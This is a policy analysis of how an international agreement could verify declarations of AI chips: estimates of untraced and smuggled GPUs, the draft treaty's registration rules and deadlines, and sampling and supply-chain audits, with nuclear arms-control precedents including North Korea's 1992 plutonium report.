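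Older chips are harder to locate than new ones. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) found 460,904 Hopper chips in publicly known clusters, about 11% of the 4 million that Huang reported. It found only 41,208 A100s, less than 5% of the number Nvidia probably sold in 2022 alone.

Koopmanschap and Barten use ownership to set a rough limit on the size of a hidden cluster. They start from the 4.5 million H100-equivalents with no named company as owner and, judging that researchers could trace much of this, put the limit at about one million. They did not calculate that reduction, and the upper estimates for smuggling into China alone exceed one million.

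### Smuggled chips

MIRI estimates that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which is newer and more detailed, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3% of the world's stock and about a third of the AI computing capacity in China.

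Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first added up court cases and press investigations about chips that left legitimate supply chains. These cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost 90%. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. In the other, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

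The researchers then discounted for allegations that may be false and scaled up for undetected smuggling. They assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. They based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Their median estimate was 530,000.

The second method is based on the black market inside China. The researchers multiplied the probable number of sellers in 2024, 38 to 150, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be about 200 to 12,000. They then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer, and reached a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

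The two results agree well, but neither is strong evidence. Some cases appear in both, and the second method takes several assumptions from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2025). That study estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. It also describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings. These implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the study describes the data as patchy and probably unreliable.

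Epoch AI assumes that smugglers mostly obtained chips through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies rather than the biggest buyers. The smuggled chips would then be among the 3.36 million H100-equivalents in the "other owners" category, making up about a fifth of that total at the median estimate and almost half at the top of the range.

### Chinese chips and stored dies

Estimates of Chinese production vary more than those for Nvidia, and no foreign company's accounts can resolve the differences. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, equivalent to 530,000 H100s. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treats 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate.

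Part of the disagreement may be about what to count. To make an AI chip, a packaging plant joins memory to one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. Until the United States tightened its export controls, Huawei obtained dies from TSMC and imported memory. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. If so, imported parts went into as many as 600,000 of the 800,000 chips that Huawei made in 2025.

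These figures don't show how many imported dies Huawei still had in storage at the end of the year. Stored dies are a problem for an agreement because they take up little space, use no electricity and do not count as AI chips until somebody packages them. A state could truthfully declare every finished chip and still assemble more afterwards. Huawei would need enough memory to go with the dies, so a baseline declaration would have to cover both. About 13,000 finished units of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, equal 10,000 H100s on paper.

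Chinese companies also bought many chips legally before the controls began in October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that they bought 10–20% of the A100s Nvidia had sold by then. The trading firm High-Flyer, which later founded the AI developer DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, according to a Financial Times report cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Ten thousand A100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about a week.

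### Custom chips, resale and gaming cards

Google and Amazon have put most of their TPU and Trainium chips in their own data centres, so there are few outside sales from which to count them. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs amount to between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and the gap between those figures is larger than China's entire legal stock. Meta has said that it uses hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, which Epoch AI does not count, although most are probably much weaker than an H100. The few owners are easy to name, but one could leave tens of thousands of chips off a declaration and the total would still look plausible from outside.

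Epoch AI bases its estimates of who owns chips mainly on sales by chipmakers, so it can miss later resales. Chips that it counts as retired may also have gone to other users. It assumes, for example, that CoreWeave retired about half of its 17,000 chips from 2022 during the following year. Chinese dealers have told reporters of orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time. Three hundred H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days.

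Epoch AI also leaves out gaming cards, professional graphics cards and chips for cars. Data-centre products bring in close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue, so gaming cards add little to the world's computing capacity. But there are many of them, scattered among private owners whom no register could realistically cover.

### What governments know and the public does not

Epoch AI works from public sources, while governments can also use customs data, export licences, company records and intelligence. Many chips unplaced in the balance are therefore known to some government. The Megaspeed case shows how private records can help. The gap of 50,000 chips was discovered because somebody could compare import figures with Nvidia's own inspections.

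Even Nvidia has limited knowledge of where its chips go, because it sells many of them to companies that build servers and pass them on. In its annual report, it estimates its revenue from these indirect customers using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. Inspections can also fail. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee cites reporting that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

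A government also knows much more about its own country's companies than about foreign ones. The United States can ask Nvidia for sales records, and China can ask Huawei, but neither has the same access to the other's companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers, and expresses the hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's stock.

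The Chinese government may know about chips that smugglers hid from the US government. Quartz reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts, which would be hard to do without local officials noticing. Under a treaty, China would have to declare these chips, so a full count would depend on whether it was willing to. Even an honest declaration would omit chips that a private owner had hidden from every government.

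### How long one per cent of the untraced chips would need

Suppose that a state had hidden 1% of the chips with no traced owner. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The chips with no traced owner are the 3.36 million H100-equivalents in the "other owners" category, so the hidden stock is 33,600.
- Each H100-equivalent performs 10^15 operations a second, as in MIRI's example.
- The chips work together in one place, or in a few places with fast connections.

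The stock would then reach 10^24 FLOP in about eight hours and 10^26 FLOP in 34 days. At 30% utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, the times would be 28 hours and 115 days. The figures in hours are theoretical. China's 1.12 million H100-equivalents have no company's name attached to them. If they also counted as untraced, the hidden stock would be about 45,000 H100-equivalents and the 10^26 FLOP run would take 26 days.

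The 1% figure is only an illustration. The "other owners" are mostly dozens of smaller cloud companies in many countries, and one state could not easily collect chips from all of them. Chips that smugglers have already brought into one country would be a more likely source. The hidden stock would draw about 40 megawatts, enough for 37,000 American homes, so its owner would have to hide a large data centre or many small ones.

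The next table reverses the calculation and shows how small a share of each stock would be enough for a training run of about four months. A run of that length needs 100 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP and 10,000 to reach 10^26.

| Stock | H100-equivalents | Part needed for 10^24 FLOP | Part needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No publicly known site | 11 million | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| No traced owner | 3.36 million | 1 in 33,600 | 1 in 336 |
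| Smuggled into China (median) | 660,000 | 1 in 6,600 | 1 in 66 |
| Missing in the Megaspeed case | 111,000 | 1 in 1,110 | 1 in 11 |

Public totals are much too imprecise to reveal stocks of this size. The error Epoch AI corrected in April 2026 was 100 times the stock needed for 10^26 FLOP and 10,000 times the stock needed for 10^24. Even if the world total were accurate to within 1%, it would still be uncertain by 200,000 H100-equivalents. A verifier would have to account for chips one by one, using serial numbers and sales records, and could use the world total only to detect very large omissions.

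## Declaring existing chips when an agreement begins

To account for chips one by one, a verifier needs each state to list the AI chips on its territory. Earlier arms treaties also began with lists. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed their largest warships and the tonnage of each. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear forces, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where all their strategic weapons were. That treaty limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers, all government-owned. A baseline declaration of AI chips would list millions of objects, most of them privately owned.

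### Existing chips or only new ones

The simplest declaration would register only chips made after the agreement takes effect. Inspectors would need access to a few factories and to the data centres that receive new chips, and no state would have to reveal the chips it already owns. The unregistered share of the world's computing capacity would also shrink quickly, since chipmakers sold about half of the existing stock in 2025.

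Scher and colleagues reject this option because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, whatever their share of the total. Under their assumptions about speed, xAI's 550,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days, and registering new chips elsewhere would not change that. They also reject a voluntary register because some owners would refuse to take part, and the American and Chinese governments would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

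Diplomats have argued for three decades over the same choice about fissile material, the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. A proposed treaty would end its production for weapons, but states disagree about whether the treaty should also cover existing stocks. Those that want to include stocks tend to call it a "fissile material treaty", while those that want only a production ban add the word "cut-off", according to *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. In 1995 the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon reported on setting up a negotiating committee at the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva that works by consensus. A working paper posted by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists his report among the most significant results of thirty years of work, but negotiations have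 still not begun.

Pakistan objects to a treaty that covers only future production of fissile material because India has a larger stockpile. Its ambassador Zamir Akram gave this reason in 2014, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014). Akram also complained that the main nuclear exporters had lifted trade sanctions on India but not on Pakistan. In 2025 Pakistan again called a treaty limited to future production a "non-starter" that would perpetuate the imbalance in stockpiles.

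A register of only new AI chips would preserve an even larger imbalance. The five biggest American owners have about eight times as much AI computing capacity as China, even when China's total includes Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips. China could therefore make Pakistan's argument. But it also has a reason to prefer a narrow register, because a full one would reveal its smuggled chips and give Washington its first reliable count of Chinese computing capacity. Unlike India's lead, the American lead would also fade, because AI chips break down or fall far behind newer ones within a decade, while plutonium remains usable for thousands of years.

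A compromise is possible because states can declare a stock without giving it up. *Taking Stock of the Fissile Material Cut off Treaty Process* (2024), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, notes that a treaty could require states to report their fissile material. States would probably eliminate that material through separate disarmament steps, whether or not the treaty covered existing stocks. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues applies a similar idea to chips. Owners keep their chips and may go on using them for permitted work, such as running older models, provided the chips are in a monitored facility. Declaring stocks would not satisfy a state with Pakistan's objection, because the imbalance would remain. But it would give the verifier a list of existing chips, which a treaty covering only new production would not.

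### The smallest cluster that counts

The draft treaty covers any cluster of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on the same job. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would therefore be covered, but two would not. A single rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, at about 180 H100-equivalents, is more than ten times the limit.

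Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s, which few private individuals would reach. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and links of 25 gigabits a second are faster than internet connections outside data centres. The limit also fits the training thresholds, since a cluster of 16 would need about two years for a prohibited run. They considered 16 low enough when combined with a ban on research into better algorithms, but would have the treaty's technical body lower the limit, perhaps to eight, if necessary.

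They did not choose a lower number at the outset, partly because inspectors would struggle to find smaller clusters. They think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

A higher limit would therefore make the declaration easier to check. If the agreement banned only runs above 10^26 FLOP, the same two-year reasoning would give a limit of about 1,600 H100s, which would cost $50 million. Few universities or start-ups would have to declare anything, and the register would still contain most of the world's AI computing capacity, because most chips are in relatively few facilities. In 2023, Baker assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year and cited estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres in the world. The International Atomic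 Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out 2,900 field inspections in 2019, enough to visit each of those data centres several times.

Arms control has precedents for starting with what inspectors can verify. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. For instance, states that accept the IAEA's stricter rules also report small amounts of nuclear material that they could previously leave out.

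The drawback is that owners of smaller clusters can prepare for a stricter limit. If the parties began at 1,600 H100-equivalents and later moved to 100, anyone with 500 chips would have had years to disperse them without breaking a rule. In principle, the draft treaty lets the head of the technical body lower the limit at once in an emergency, but the new limit would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

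Owners of chips below the limit would not have to register anything, but they could not combine small sets into a covered cluster or rotate them among sites to avoid monitoring. States would also make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues considered registering every such chip, but decided against it because they expect few loose chips to remain after states catalogue the clusters.

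### What the register contains

Article V of the draft treaty lists what a state must report about the AI chips in its covered clusters:

- their location
- their type
- their quantity
- their serial numbers or other unique identifiers, "where available"
- the interconnects, meaning the links between the chips.

The type and number of chips at a site determine its computing capacity, and the interconnects show how well the chips could work together on one large training run. Inspectors can use serial numbers to confirm that the chips in a building are the ones declared. Scher and Thiergart propose combining this check with a physical count.

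The words "where available" weaken the register, because a chip without a number could stand in for any other of its type. Baker's scheme avoids this problem by requiring every advanced AI chip to have a unique identifier. States could require factories to put identifiers on new chips, but somebody would have to tag existing chips that lack readable numbers while inspectors watched.

Baker's list would also be broader than MIRI's. It would cover individual cutting-edge AI chips, whatever the size of the cluster, as well as the machines that make them. Data-centre-quality chips could only be in factories, data centres, storage sites or destruction plants, or in transit between them for a limited time. If inspectors found such a chip in an office or an unlisted warehouse, that would be a violation, whereas under MIRI's draft they would first have to show that the chip belonged to a cluster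 above the limit. Baker presented this as an illustration of what nuclear methods could achieve, not a policy recommendation, and left open which kinds of chips it should cover.

START I was stricter than either proposal about changes to the data. The table compares the three.

| | MIRI's draft treaty | Baker's scheme | START I |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states list | AI chips in clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them | Strategic nuclear weapons and their sites |
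| Identification | Serial numbers where available | Unique identifier on every chip | Unique identifiers on mobile missiles |
| First deadline | Register 120 days after entry into force | Not specified | Site diagrams 30 days after signature |
| Updates | Every 90 days | Regularly | Within five days of each change |

The register could accidentally omit broken chips and stored dies that have not yet been packaged into chips. Owners may regard broken chips as scrap, but under the draft treaty, broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction. The draft defines AI chips as specialised integrated circuits and leaves the details to an annex, which would have to state whether unpackaged dies count.

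### The 120-day deadline and the two-year search

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state must submit its register and gather all covered clusters into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into larger monitored buildings and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Scher and colleagues concede that the moves could take a long time, since some of those buildings would first need more capacity.

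After that, nobody could move AI chips without giving 14 days' notice and getting the technical body's approval, and inspectors could watch the move. In an emergency, the owner could move the chips first and the state would report it as soon as practicable. Because the rule applies to any planned transfer, a company would have to wait two weeks to send a single faulty chip for repair. A practical version would need an exception for small shipments, with a cap on their total so that nobody could empty a data centre a few chips at a time.

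Baker proposes requiring each site to keep a chip for a minimum period before sending it on. Otherwise, a site could always claim that the chips an inspector asked to see had just left.

An appendix to the draft treaty sets out a timetable that starts with the largest clusters. The table shows the deadlines next to the time that clusters at the edges of each size band would need for a 10^24 FLOP training run.

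| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Deadline for monitoring | Time needed by the smallest cluster | Time needed by the largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | 3 hours or less |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 116 days | 12 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years | 116 days |

Each deadline is close to the time the smallest cluster in its band would need to finish a prohibited run, so a cluster of just over 1,000 chips would come under monitoring shortly before it could finish. Larger clusters in the same band could finish well before monitoring began. The owner of 9,000 H100s, for example, would need less than a day and a half, but inspectors might not arrive until day 10. To close this gap, the parties could order all owners to stop training on day 1, but they could not yet check whether owners in the lower bands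 had obeyed.

On day 1, owners of covered clusters would have to report them to their governments. Officials and foreign inspectors would go to the largest data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. By day 10, governments would have used sales records and interviews with people who build and maintain data centres to find the next-largest ones. By day 100, owners should have reported every covered cluster, and governments would have passed the reports to the international inspectors. Governments would spend the rest of the two years looking for clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

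The first steps would work only if governments had prepared for them. Scher and colleagues expect states to be tracking all clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect. In notes on Article V, they describe a slower version, with ten days for clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. They warn that the slower version gives states more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centres.

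The timetable doesn't fit the text of Article V, which requires each state to locate and list all covered clusters within 120 days. A state that discovered a cluster of 50 chips in month 18 would have missed the deadline by more than a year, even if it had searched honestly. On this reading, most states with large computing industries would probably be in breach from day 121. Officials would then have a reason not to report late discoveries, since each report would show that the original register was wrong.

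Negotiators could avoid this by separating the owner's duty from the state's. Owners would have 120 days to report. The state would have to run an agreed search over two years and report whatever it found, with no penalty for late declarations if it reported chips promptly after finding them. But during those two years, both governments would know the register was incomplete, and the other side could not tell whether a missing cluster was a mistake or a deception.

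### Before the agreement takes effect

START I entered into force more than three years after it was signed. An AI agreement might move faster, but companies and governments would still have months to prepare. Article V bans owners from splitting clusters to escape the register, but the ban would bind nobody until the agreement took effect. During the talks, someone with 160 H100s could divide them among ten buildings, 16 in each, and never have to declare them. International law requires a state that has signed a treaty not to defeat its purpose before it enters into force, but this rule is vague and does not apply before signature.

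States would also have reasons to withhold chips. A state withdrawing from MIRI's agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or destroy all its covered clusters during that time. The other parties would only know to ask for the chips on the register. A government that doubted the agreement would last might therefore keep some chips off the register as insurance, even if it had no plans for a prohibited run.

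Early disclosure would leave governments less opportunity to hide chips before the baseline declaration. Scher and colleagues describe a possible sequence in which the United States and China first make limited declarations, then exchange confidential annual reports on the hardware, location and capacity of the data centres that run their most consequential AI systems. Other states could volunteer the number of their large data centres. A government that had reported a site would have to explain any chips that disappeared from it before the baseline declaration. Intelligence agencies could also gather their own information on the other side's data centres during the talks.

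The parties to START I began verification work before the treaty was in force. According to the US State Department's *Annex J to the MOU*, each side had to provide scale diagrams of the sites open to inspection, showing their boundaries and road and rail entrances, within 30 days of signing. A separate agreement, signed on the same day as the treaty, provided for early exhibitions of the weapons, according to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists. New START, which replaced START I in 2011, set a tighter schedule after entry into force. The two sides had 45 days for their first exchange of data and could begin inspections after 60 days, DefenceTalk reported.

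A freeze on movements could start at signature, with the 14-day notice rule applying from then on. To discourage owners from splitting clusters during the talks, the agreement could also require them to declare what they held on an earlier date, such as the day negotiations were announced. An owner who had since divided a cluster would have to list the original cluster and say where each part went. Sales records could contradict a false declaration, but they would help little with chips traded on the black market.

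Scher and colleagues also suggest paying owners to declare their chips. Governments could buy the chips, or owners could keep them in a monitored facility in return for subsidised electricity. Governments could also buy broken chips, at a lower price, so that nobody repaired them for use elsewhere. In the United States, the government could take chips for public use if it paid fair compensation. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing capacity in China is equivalent to 660,000 H100s, which would cost about $20 billion at the 2025 price.

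Money alone may not persuade owners of smuggled chips to declare them. Investigators can use a chip's serial number to find its first buyer and then the people who broke export rules, so a complete Chinese register would give American prosecutors leads. Both China and the United States would therefore have to offer an amnesty. The United States could promise not to use the register in export-control cases, or limit the promise to chips that owners declared by the deadline. Either promise would reward some smugglers, and Congress might reject it.

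In November 2026 the United States and China were still far from exchanging chip inventories. The United States and nine partners, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Their cooperation could produce better records of where chips went. But China did not sign, and its foreign ministry responded by criticising closed and exclusive groupings.

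### Honest mistakes, military chips and trade secrets

Some omissions would be innocent. A university may have forgotten about old servers, or a company may not realise that three machines in one building count as a cluster. The 90-day updates would give states regular chances to correct such errors, but a correction does not prove good faith. Baker notes that Iran told the IAEA about a secret enrichment plant shortly before Western governments made it public, reportedly because it had learned that their intelligence services had found it. The IAEA could judge Iran's intent from the size of the plant and the timing of the disclosure, but a late report of 40 chips would give a verifier much less evidence.

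Military and intelligence agencies would be less willing to report their chips. Article V covers every cluster within a state's jurisdiction, and exempting government computers would make them an obvious place to hide a prohibited training run. Baker thinks governments could accept disclosing where their chips are, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Defence ministries might still see the register as a list of targets, because Scher and colleagues want chips gathered in known places partly so that other states could disable them if their owner tried to break out of the agreement.

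START I limited how precise the data on sensitive locations were and who could see them. According to FAS, states generally gave coordinates only to the nearest minute, and a minute of latitude is nearly two kilometres. The separate agreement on coordinates and site diagrams was classified. The US State Department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* also grouped notifications by when governments could release the information, and one group could be released after three months.

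A register that listed every cluster and its interconnects would reveal how much computing power each company had, which chipmakers and cloud providers now largely keep private. To keep this information out of the public record, the technical body could adopt the rule in the IAEA's statute that forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets.

The START I model protects companies less well against a foreign government. The treaty kept data from the public but gave them to the rival state, which already knew much about the weapons and did not compete to sell them. American companies would worry that Beijing might pass their data to Chinese competitors, and Chinese companies would have the same worry about Washington. Companies' secrets could be better protected if only the technical body saw the full register. But each government would then have to trust that body's count, and Scher and colleagues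 expect both to insist on verifying compliance for themselves.

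## Auditing a declaration for missing chips

A register of AI chips may list chips that do not exist or are somewhere else, and it may leave out chips that do exist. Nuclear inspectors check for these two kinds of error separately, asking whether a declaration is correct (everything in it is true) and whether it is complete (nothing is missing). They can test correctness at the listed sites, but to test completeness they need information that did not come from the declaring state.

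An auditor needs both tests because a violator can either leave hidden chips out of its declaration or list them at a false location. Suppose a company bought 10,000 chips and moved 500 of them to a secret site. If it declares only the other 9,500, every entry is true, but anyone with the sales records can see that 500 are missing. If it declares all 10,000 at its data centre, the total matches the sales records, but inspectors who visit may find that 500 chips are not there.

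### Checking the chips on the list

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start this work immediately, because it requires access to data centres but no new technology. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left afterwards. Baker describes two kinds of inspection. In one, inspectors pick chip identifiers at random from the register and ask the operator to show them the chips. In the other, they look for chips that are not on the register. They count the chips in the server rooms, search rooms that supposedly contain none, and compare the building with its plans to find hidden rooms. Other inspectors check what leaves through the exits, so that staff cannot move chips around ahead of the search.

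Inspectors also have to verify that each chip matches its label. An owner could fill a server with dummies, which are circuit boards without a working processor, or replace good chips with broken or older ones. Smugglers have reportedly copied serial numbers onto other machines to pass an inspection. Inspectors who only counted machines and read labels would miss all of this.

Inspectors could catch most substitutes by timing a calculation on each chip. An H100 finishes a given calculation in a known time, which a dummy, a dead chip or an A100 cannot match. Inspectors would have to disconnect the server from the network first, since a dummy could otherwise pass the calculation to a real chip elsewhere. The test interrupts the owner's work, and it confirms the type of chip but not whether it is the particular chip on the register. An owner with several sites could therefore show inspectors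 the same working chips at each one. Checking all the sites at nearly the same time would make this much harder. Inspectors did so at South Africa's nuclear facilities in August 1992, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993).

Some recent chips can also prove their identity with a private key, a secret number that the chip stores and uses to sign messages. Nvidia writes such a key into each H100 at the factory. Anyone who extracted the key could make another device impersonate the chip. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main weakness of using keys to confirm a chip's location, and Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a determined state. The verifier would also have to trust the company that issued the keys, so China would depend on Nvidia and the United States on Huawei.

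### How many chips to check

Inspectors cannot test millions of chips in this way, but a random sample may be enough. Suppose a fraction f of the entries is false. Each entry that inspectors pick has a probability of 1 − f of being genuine, so the chance that all n picks are genuine is (1 − f)^n. To find at least one false entry with confidence C, they need this chance to be no greater than 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives:

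n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − f)

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry when 1% of entries are false, inspectors need to check 299 chips at random (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, rounded up). If 1% or more of the register's entries were false, all 299 chips would turn out to be genuine less than 5% of the time. The probability that a register that passes is honest also depends on how likely the state was to cheat in the first place, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

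The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the register. For 30,000 chips or 3 million, 299 are enough, but the number rises steeply as the share of false entries falls.

| Share of entries that are false | Checks for 95% confidence | Checks for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The share of false entries that inspectors need to detect depends on the training threshold. A violator with about four months needs 10,000 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP but only 100 to reach 10^24. If China declared the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to its companies, and each were a single chip, inspectors would need about 335 checks to detect 10,000 false entries and about 33,600 to detect 100. For the 14.3 million H100-equivalents of the five largest American owners, they would need about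 4,300 and 430,000 checks, respectively. Baker recommends sampling when there are many false entries and not vastly more genuine ones. A large country's register would not meet that condition under a ban at 10^24 FLOP.

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every fake they see. If they miss half of them, they need 598 checks instead of 299. It also assumes that they pick chips from the whole register, which could mean travelling to hundreds of places. Suppose a state has 100 equally large sites and has put all its false entries at one of them. If inspectors save time by visiting only 30 sites, they have a 30% chance of visiting that site, however many chips they test at each. To have a 95% chance, they must visit 95 sites.

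Honest owners make mistakes in their registers too. The IAEA found that errors in nuclear reporting were common and that inspectors normally cleared them up by looking more closely. If 1% of the entries in a chip register were wrong for innocent reasons, such as mistyped numbers or chips away for repair, a sample of 299 would turn up about three errors. Inspectors would have to follow up each one to tell whether the owner had been careless or dishonest.

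### Chips that are on no list

Sampling listed chips cannot show that a register is complete. If two states each list a million genuine chips, and one also has 50,000 unlisted chips, inspectors would find no false entries in either state, even if they checked every listed chip. That result is equally likely whether or not a state is hiding chips, so it is not evidence either way.

Inspectors can look for chips missing from a declaration by drawing their sample from a list that the declaring state did not write. Financial auditors look for missing transactions in a similar way, by checking whether invoices and delivery notes appear in the accounts. Inspectors could pick serial numbers from the chipmakers' production records and ask where each chip is. Its last known owner would have to show the chip, name the next owner or prove that the chip no longer exists.

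The sampling formula can then test whether a declaration is complete, with f as the share of all chips made that are hidden. Inspectors would have to trace about 6,000 serial numbers to detect 10,000 hidden chips among 20.2 million, again counting each H100-equivalent as one chip, and about 600,000 to detect 100 hidden chips.

Innocent gaps in the records would make this harder. If owners had scrapped or resold 2% of all chips without keeping proof, a sample of 6,000 would contain about 120 unaccounted-for chips. Inspectors would have to investigate all of them, though on average only three would come from a hidden stock of 10,000. The share of chips missing for innocent reasons would probably be larger for A100s, many of which have changed hands or broken down, than for chips sold in 2025.

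### Matching the register against other records

A verifier with full sales records could check the whole register against them. Scher and colleagues propose collecting the past few years' sales records from chip companies, distributors and server builders. Each government would compare complete records with the clusters that its own companies report, while international inspectors would spot-check limited samples. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified government programmes bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

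Serial numbers would let inspectors identify which chips are missing from a declaration. Suppose Nvidia's records show 10,000 chips going to a server builder, which sold 8,000 of them to a company in Shanghai and the rest to a distributor in Singapore. If the Chinese register lists only 7,900 chips for the Shanghai company, inspectors know the serial numbers of the missing 100 and their last recorded owner. But if the distributor sold its 2,000 chips to a firm that has since closed, inspectors may be left with only the firm's name. The table shows what each kind of record could contribute.

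| Records | What inspectors could learn | Where they could lose track | Who would have to open the books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and packaging plants | How many dies and finished chips each chip designer received | Stored dies, and chips written off as faulty | TSMC and its competitors, including those in China |
| Chip designers | Serial numbers, models and first buyers | Sales to companies that pass the chips on | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei |
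| Server builders and distributors | Which chips went into which server, and who bought it | Resellers, shell companies and dishonest staff | Dell, HPE, Supermicro, Lenovo and many smaller firms |
| Customs | Importer, date and declared contents | False descriptions and re-export through third countries | Exporting, importing and transit states |
| Cloud companies | Chips in service and customers who rent them | Old chips sold on, and chips kept off the books | American, Chinese and other cloud companies |

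Records can also expose a false explanation, because a state that invents one may not know what a foreign supplier wrote down. Baker recounts that Syria told the IAEA it had bought certain materials for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents indicated that they were for filtering acid.

Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain tracking as very useful to domestic officials for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or fewer. For international inspectors, they rate it as very useful even for clusters of 16. This is surprising because foreign inspectors would see less of the records. The higher rating may make sense for state projects that buy chips in bulk, but it seems optimistic for a few dozen chips bought second-hand.

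Checking a declaration against company records is least reliable when the declaring state controls the companies. For Huawei's chips, the Chinese government has authority over the designer, the factories and most of the buyers, so their records could all agree and still be false. Foreign inspectors would need a figure from outside China, and they could use the amount of memory that foreign makers delivered. Each model of AI chip needs a fixed amount of memory (an H100 has five stacks), so these deliveries set an upper limit on the number of chips. That limit no longer holds once Chinese factories make enough memory of their own.

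China would have a similar problem with American chips, since Washington has authority over Nvidia and its largest customers. But TSMC and the South Korean memory makers have their own production figures, which an American company could not easily change. Taiwan and South Korea would have to let foreign inspectors see what these companies sold to their customers. Taiwan's participation would be awkward, because Beijing claims it as its territory and most international organisations exclude it.

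### North Korea's first plutonium report

North Korea sent the IAEA its initial report on nuclear material, the equivalent of a baseline declaration, on 4 May 1992. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, writes that the report revealed several plants the agency had not officially known about, including one for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it claimed to have separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. It claimed to have made no more.

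Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste left over from making it. The mix of isotopes (variants of an element with different weights) in plutonium depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor. Plutonium and waste from the same operation should also match. By July 1992, inspectors were finding inconsistencies. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel, and the waste did not match the plutonium. The agency could not tell whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms. The nuclear analyst David Albright said there might be enough for one or two weapons.

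American satellite images showed two structures that looked like stores for nuclear waste and were not in the report. North Korea had camouflaged them, partly by planting trees. It allowed a brief visit to one of them in September 1992 but showed only the visible floor. The agency later received information that there was another level underground. North Korea refused further access, saying these were military sites. When the agency formally insisted, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

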